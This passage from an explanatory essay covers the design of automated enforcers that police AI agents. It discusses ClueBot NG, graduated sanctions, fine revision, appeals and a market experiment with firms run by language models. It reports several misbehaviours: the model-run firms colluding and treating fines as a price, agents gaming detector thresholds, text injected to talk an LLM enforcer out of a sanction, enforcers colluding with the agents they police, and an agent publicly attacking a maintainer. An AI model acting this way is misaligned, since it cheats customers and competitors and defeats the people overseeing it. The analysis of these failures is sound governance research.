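If both enforcers run on the same language model, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose an agent compares hundreds of lens prices a day because it buys equipment for a photography school, and Warden mistakes this for reselling. A second copy of the model, reading the same log, will probably make the same mistake. If the second copy confirms half of Warden's false flags instead of 1%, 49 of the about 230 agents that both enforcers flag are innocent, or more than one in five.

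Using another company's model for enforcement only partly reduces the risk of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

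It is probably better to give the second enforcer different evidence. The price service could add a made-up product to its results and check whether the product turns up in a rival's catalogue. The photography school's agent would pass this check even if its searches looked suspicious. A reseller could also pass by filtering out products that no other source lists. The check would therefore have gaps, but different ones from Warden's.

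### ClueBot NG

Wikipedia has used an automated enforcer, ClueBot NG, since 2010. This machine-learning program scores new edits for signs of vandalism, undoes those that score above a threshold and warns the editor. It mostly polices people, but its operators face the same choice as Warden's operators.

The operators of ClueBot NG, a bot that undoes vandalism on Wikipedia, decide what share of good edits they are willing to undo by mistake and set the bot's threshold to match. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot catches about 55% of vandalism when it is allowed to undo 0.25% of good edits, and about 40% when the limit is 0.1%. The operators moved from the first setting to the second. Out of 10,000 edits of which 500 are vandalism, the stricter setting wrongly undoes about 14 fewer good edits but misses about 75 more acts of vandalism. These rates come from a random sample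 of edits that at least two people had reviewed. They leave out the effect of a final set of filters, which removes some of the false positives.

In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a defender of the bot called its 0.25% false-positive rate acceptable in exchange for eliminating over half of vandalism, and added that most of the wrongly undone edits were of poor quality. Elsewhere on the page, another participant said it was discouraging for a user to feel like "prey to a machine" and then face an "arduous" appeal. The operators could make appeals easier without changing the bot's threshold.

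ClueBot NG stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker used these gaps as a natural experiment in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013). They found that while the bot was down, other bots and human volunteers eventually undid the bad edits it would have caught, but the time it took to undo a bad edit almost doubled.

An enforcer that misses most violations can still be very useful if someone else deals with the rest. ClueBot NG can keep its false-positive rate low, even though this means missing more vandalism, because thousands of people also read the articles and can fix what it misses. If only Warden looks for resellers, any it misses will keep reselling, so the price service has a stronger reason to tolerate false flags or pay for a second kind of check.

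### Graduated sanctions

An enforcer can also make its mistakes less harmful by starting with a small penalty. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. She reported that communities that had lasted tended to use "graduated sanctions", which depended on an offence's seriousness and context. First offenders often paid very little. Ostrom argued that even a small penalty reminds the offender of the rule and assures everyone else that monitors are catching violations, so those who obey don't feel like fools.

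Some of this should apply to software. An agent can learn from a first warning about a rule it may never have read, and the warning does almost no harm to a wrongly accused developer. If Warden checks every agent once a month and its mistakes are random, an innocent agent has an 11% chance of at least one false flag in a year but only a 0.6% chance of two. Reserving real penalties for the second flag would therefore protect most innocent agents. It wouldn't protect the photography school's agent, which Warden would flag repeatedly because its searches look suspicious every month, so the warning has to give the developer a way to explain.

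Graduated sanctions have two further weaknesses when applied to agents. An agent can break a rule once without penalty on each new account, which matters a great deal if accounts are easy to get. Agents can also treat a small first fine as a price, as several of the language models that Okamoto and colleagues tested seem to have done. An enforcer can reduce this risk by stating the next penalty along with the current one, so that the agent considers the whole series.

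### Revising sanctions

A designer will seldom guess the right penalty in advance. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, propose changing it while the system runs. They tested this in a simulation of cars on a two-lane ring road, where the council fines speeding cars because it wants short trips and few stationary cars. The method works roughly as follows:

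1. The system records how busy the road is, whether there is an obstacle, whether cars obey the speed limit, and whether the council's goals are met.
2. A Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of these things depend on one another, estimates how likely the goals are to be met when cars obey the limit and when they don't.
3. If obedience helps, the system looks for a fine that would reduce speeding. If the goals are more likely to be met when cars speed, it looks for one that would allow more of it.
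4. It applies the new fine, collects more data and repeats the process until the goals are met often enough.

The third step requires an estimate of what each type of agent would pay to break the rule. In an example by Dell'Anna and colleagues, 60% of agents would pay up to 2, 30% would pay up to 3, and 10% would pay nothing. Raising the fine from 1 to 2 has no effect, because the same 90% still have a reason to break the rule. Only 30% have a reason to at a fine of 3, and none do at 4. Small increases may therefore have no effect until the fine exceeds what a large group would pay.

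This search found good fines faster than methods that ignored the data. A later version of the simulation had two rules and two traffic conditions, which gave 256 combinations of fines. In the hardest test, only three combinations met the goals. The best of six search strategies found one after about 12 revisions on average, while the others needed between 20 and 52. Twelve revisions take little time in a simulation, but a price service that needed a week of data for each revision would take three months.

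The estimates could also mislead. If agents send extra requests whenever the service is slow, violations and slowness will occur together even if the violations don't cause the slowness. The method assumes that agents' preferences are known and don't change. Developers who want a lower fine might have their agents behave in ways that make the rule look useless.

Sometimes the rule itself is flawed, and no fine will fix it. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, uses the same kind of data to rewrite prohibitions. Such data might show that the price service's limit of 60 requests a minute matters at noon but not at three in the morning.

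### Explanations, excuses and appeals

The notice of a sanction should give the rule that was broken, the evidence, the length of the penalty and a way to end it early. The notice should also go to the developer or user, because the agent may finish its task without reading it.

The enforcer also needs to recognise valid excuses. Warden's rules, like those in an example by Yan and colleagues, spare an agent in an emergency, but somebody has to tell the program about the emergency. If the agent can do so itself, it can excuse every violation. A similar problem arises in Kampik and colleagues' vaccination centre example, where a patient asks for an early appointment because he cares for a vulnerable relative. The centre has to check his claim, possibly against records from several sources.

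Checking an excuse before accepting it is safer, but a check that takes two days is useless to an agent with an urgent product recall. Warden could instead accept the excuse immediately, ask for proof later and penalise a false claim more heavily than the original violation. It could also limit how often an agent may be excused before providing proof.

Appeals deal with mistakes and with cases the rule writers didn't foresee. Ostrom found that lasting communities had quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires most larger online platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's content or suspend an account because of it. They must also handle complaints about these decisions free of charge, and may not decide them by automated means alone. It is less clear that these rules would help a user whose agent was blocked for shopping and never posted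 anything.

Appeals take time to review. A more accurate enforcer reduces the number of appeals, but also the share that come from innocent agents. If all 98 innocent agents that Warden flags appeal, along with half of the 190 violators, the price service has 193 cases to review, and about half of the appellants are innocent. With the second independent check, it has about 91 cases, and only one appellant is innocent. A reviewer who has rejected ninety bad appeals may well reject the good one too. The service could guard against this by having a different reviewer recheck a random sample of rejections.

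The timing of the penalty should depend on how easily the service can undo it. Warden can lower a limit at once and restore it if the appeal succeeds. A permanent ban should usually wait until the appeal is over, unless the agent is doing serious damage.

### An experiment with a public governance graph

The market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues combined several of these ideas. In it, sanctions curbed collusion far better than a written prohibition. Two firms, each run by a language model, chose how much to make of two products in every round. The more they made of a product, the lower its price. The researchers tested six combinations of models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions.

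The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each making one product and leaving the other to its rival. In the earlier experiment that this one was based on, a product's price was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it that the two firms made, and a firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. If the firms compete in the standard way, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make for $40 and 27 of the other, the price is about $63, and each earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes 60 units of its $40 product and none of the other, the price is $70 and each earns $1,800.

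In the first condition, no rule prohibited this. In the second, every prompt contained a notice that banned collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored. In the third, the researchers published a *governance graph*, a machine-readable list of the states a firm could be in and the events that would move it from one to another:

- **Detection.** Ordinary code, with no language model, looked for warning signs in the firms' public output, such as one firm dominating a product.
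- **Warning.** The first response was a notice with no financial penalty.
- **Fine.** If the problem continued, the firm lost 35% of a round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200.
- **Suspension.** As a last resort, the firm had to stop producing for a fixed time, such as five rounds.
- **Recovery.** Warnings and suspensions expired. Two good rounds in a row earned a credit that could lower the fine by one level.

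A separate program applied the penalties and could make only the moves that the graph allowed. It recorded each move in a log that accepted new entries but didn't allow changes to old ones. Every round, both firms received a notice with their own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

The researchers scored collusion by how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive outcome. These are the shares of runs at each level:

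| Level of collusion | No rule | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The governance graph reduced average collusion in all six combinations of models. The written prohibition had mixed effects. Pairs of firms running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the prohibition than with no rule (3.60 versus 2.93 on a scale from 0 to 4).

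The size of the fines helps explain the result. At the earlier experiment's prices, dividing the market earns a firm an extra $356 a round, and a 35% fine on $1,800 is $630. Collusion is unprofitable if the chance of a fine in a given round is above about 57%. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough.

The sanctions didn't fully deter firms, so the system still had to use them. Over the 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no enforcement. It also refused 244 requests for suspension because the firms hadn't coordinated for long enough.

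The experiment is good evidence that these models respond to a system of penalties and notices, but it can't show how much the penalties contributed. The written prohibition named no specific penalty and never changed, while firms under the governance graph received new feedback every round, including advice to diversify. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

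The collusion score also favours the governance graph, because it measures specialisation and dominance, which the detector penalised. Firms can collude without either. If each firm made 30 units of both products, the price would again be $70 and each would earn $1,500, which is more than under competition, yet the score would show no evidence of collusion. Another of the detector's signals, which looks for firms whose quantities stay unusually similar, might catch this. The main results cover market shares and profits but not prices, so they don't show whether customers paid less. Profits fell by about 16%, but fines accounted for some of that.

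### How enforcement can fail

Warden could collude with the agents it polices. A reseller's developer might pay Warden's developer to overlook its agent, or two agents built on the same model might side with each other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a taxonomy of risks by Bisconti and colleagues that includes collusion among overseers. Their safeguard is the permanent log, which lets an auditor check every sanction against the published rules. But an enforcer that ignores a violation may leave nothing in the log to check, so the auditor would need the original records of what the agents did and would have to run the detection again. Another proposal, taken from competition law, is leniency for the first participant to report the others. This requires agents willing to report, and none of the OpenAI agents that took part in the July attack on Hugging Face reported the others.

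False accusations are an easy way to hurt a competitor. A rival of Scout, the agent that shops for the woman who wants a lens, could falsely tell Warden that Scout resells prices. The Digital Services Act addresses a similar problem by requiring platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from people who often submit clearly unfounded ones. This works against repeated lies, but an accuser can start again under another name, or build up a good record and lie once when it matters most. Warden could also demand a deposit with each report and keep it if the report proves false, but that would discourage honest reports from small developers, especially when the proof is in records they can't see.

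An enforcer that runs on a language model can also be talked out of a sanction. Scout's developer could add text to its requests telling Warden to ignore them, or invent a moving story about an emergency. Leaving detection to ordinary code, as in the market experiment, prevents this because the wording of a request has no effect on code that only counts quantities. But agents can learn the code's thresholds and stay just below them. One of the conditions for relief in the experiment was a concentration score of 0.65 or less, which a firm can meet while supplying 77% of a product, compared with about 64% under normal competition at the prices given above. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. Keeping the thresholds secret would make that harder, but then honest developers wouldn't know how to comply.

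A platform may also enforce its rules for commercial advantage. The price service, for example, could have Warden enforce the rules against Scout but not against the service's own shopping agent. An outside auditor could compare how often the two agents are sanctioned for similar behaviour, but the service could pass that audit by writing a rule that only its competitors are likely to break. For example, a limit of 60 requests a minute would not affect an in-house agent that reads the database directly. The auditor would therefore have to examine the rules as well as their enforcement, and someone other than the service would have to choose the auditor.

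Finally, sanctions can escalate conflicts. The agent whose code matplotlib rejected publicly attacked the maintainer. Two enforcers could do worse if each treated the other's sanctions as violations. If each responded by doubling the previous fine, a $1 fine would grow to $1,024 after ten more fines. A cooling-off period or a cap on repeated sanctions would break the cycle. ClueBot NG, for example, normally won't undo the same person's edits to the same page twice in one day. This lets a wrongly accused editor restore an edit, but it also lets a vandal restore vandalism, which then stays until a person or another bot removes it.

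### Decisions left to people

Designers generally let people make the decisions that are hardest to reverse. ClueBot NG can undo an edit and report a persistent vandal, but a human administrator decides whether to block the account. Volunteers also had to approve the bot before it could run. In the yogurt plant that Yan and colleagues modelled, a person makes the repairs. The Digital Services Act puts qualified staff in charge of complaints.

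People had a smaller role in the market experiment. The researchers chose the rules and penalties, tested several versions and settled on one before the main runs. After that, the software could suspend a firm without human approval. This was harmless in a simulation, but on a real platform a suspension could put a developer out of business, so a person should probably approve it first.

People should also approve changes to the rules. A system like the one by Dell'Anna and colleagues could safely adjust a fine within limits its operators set. But whether the price service should allow reselling depends on what it owes its customers and competitors, which can't be determined from data on response times.

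Human approval does little good if people have too many cases to consider each one properly. The software in the market experiment took 742 enforcement actions. A person who had to approve only the suspensions would have had 12 cases to decide, or 256 if they also reviewed the requests that the software refused.
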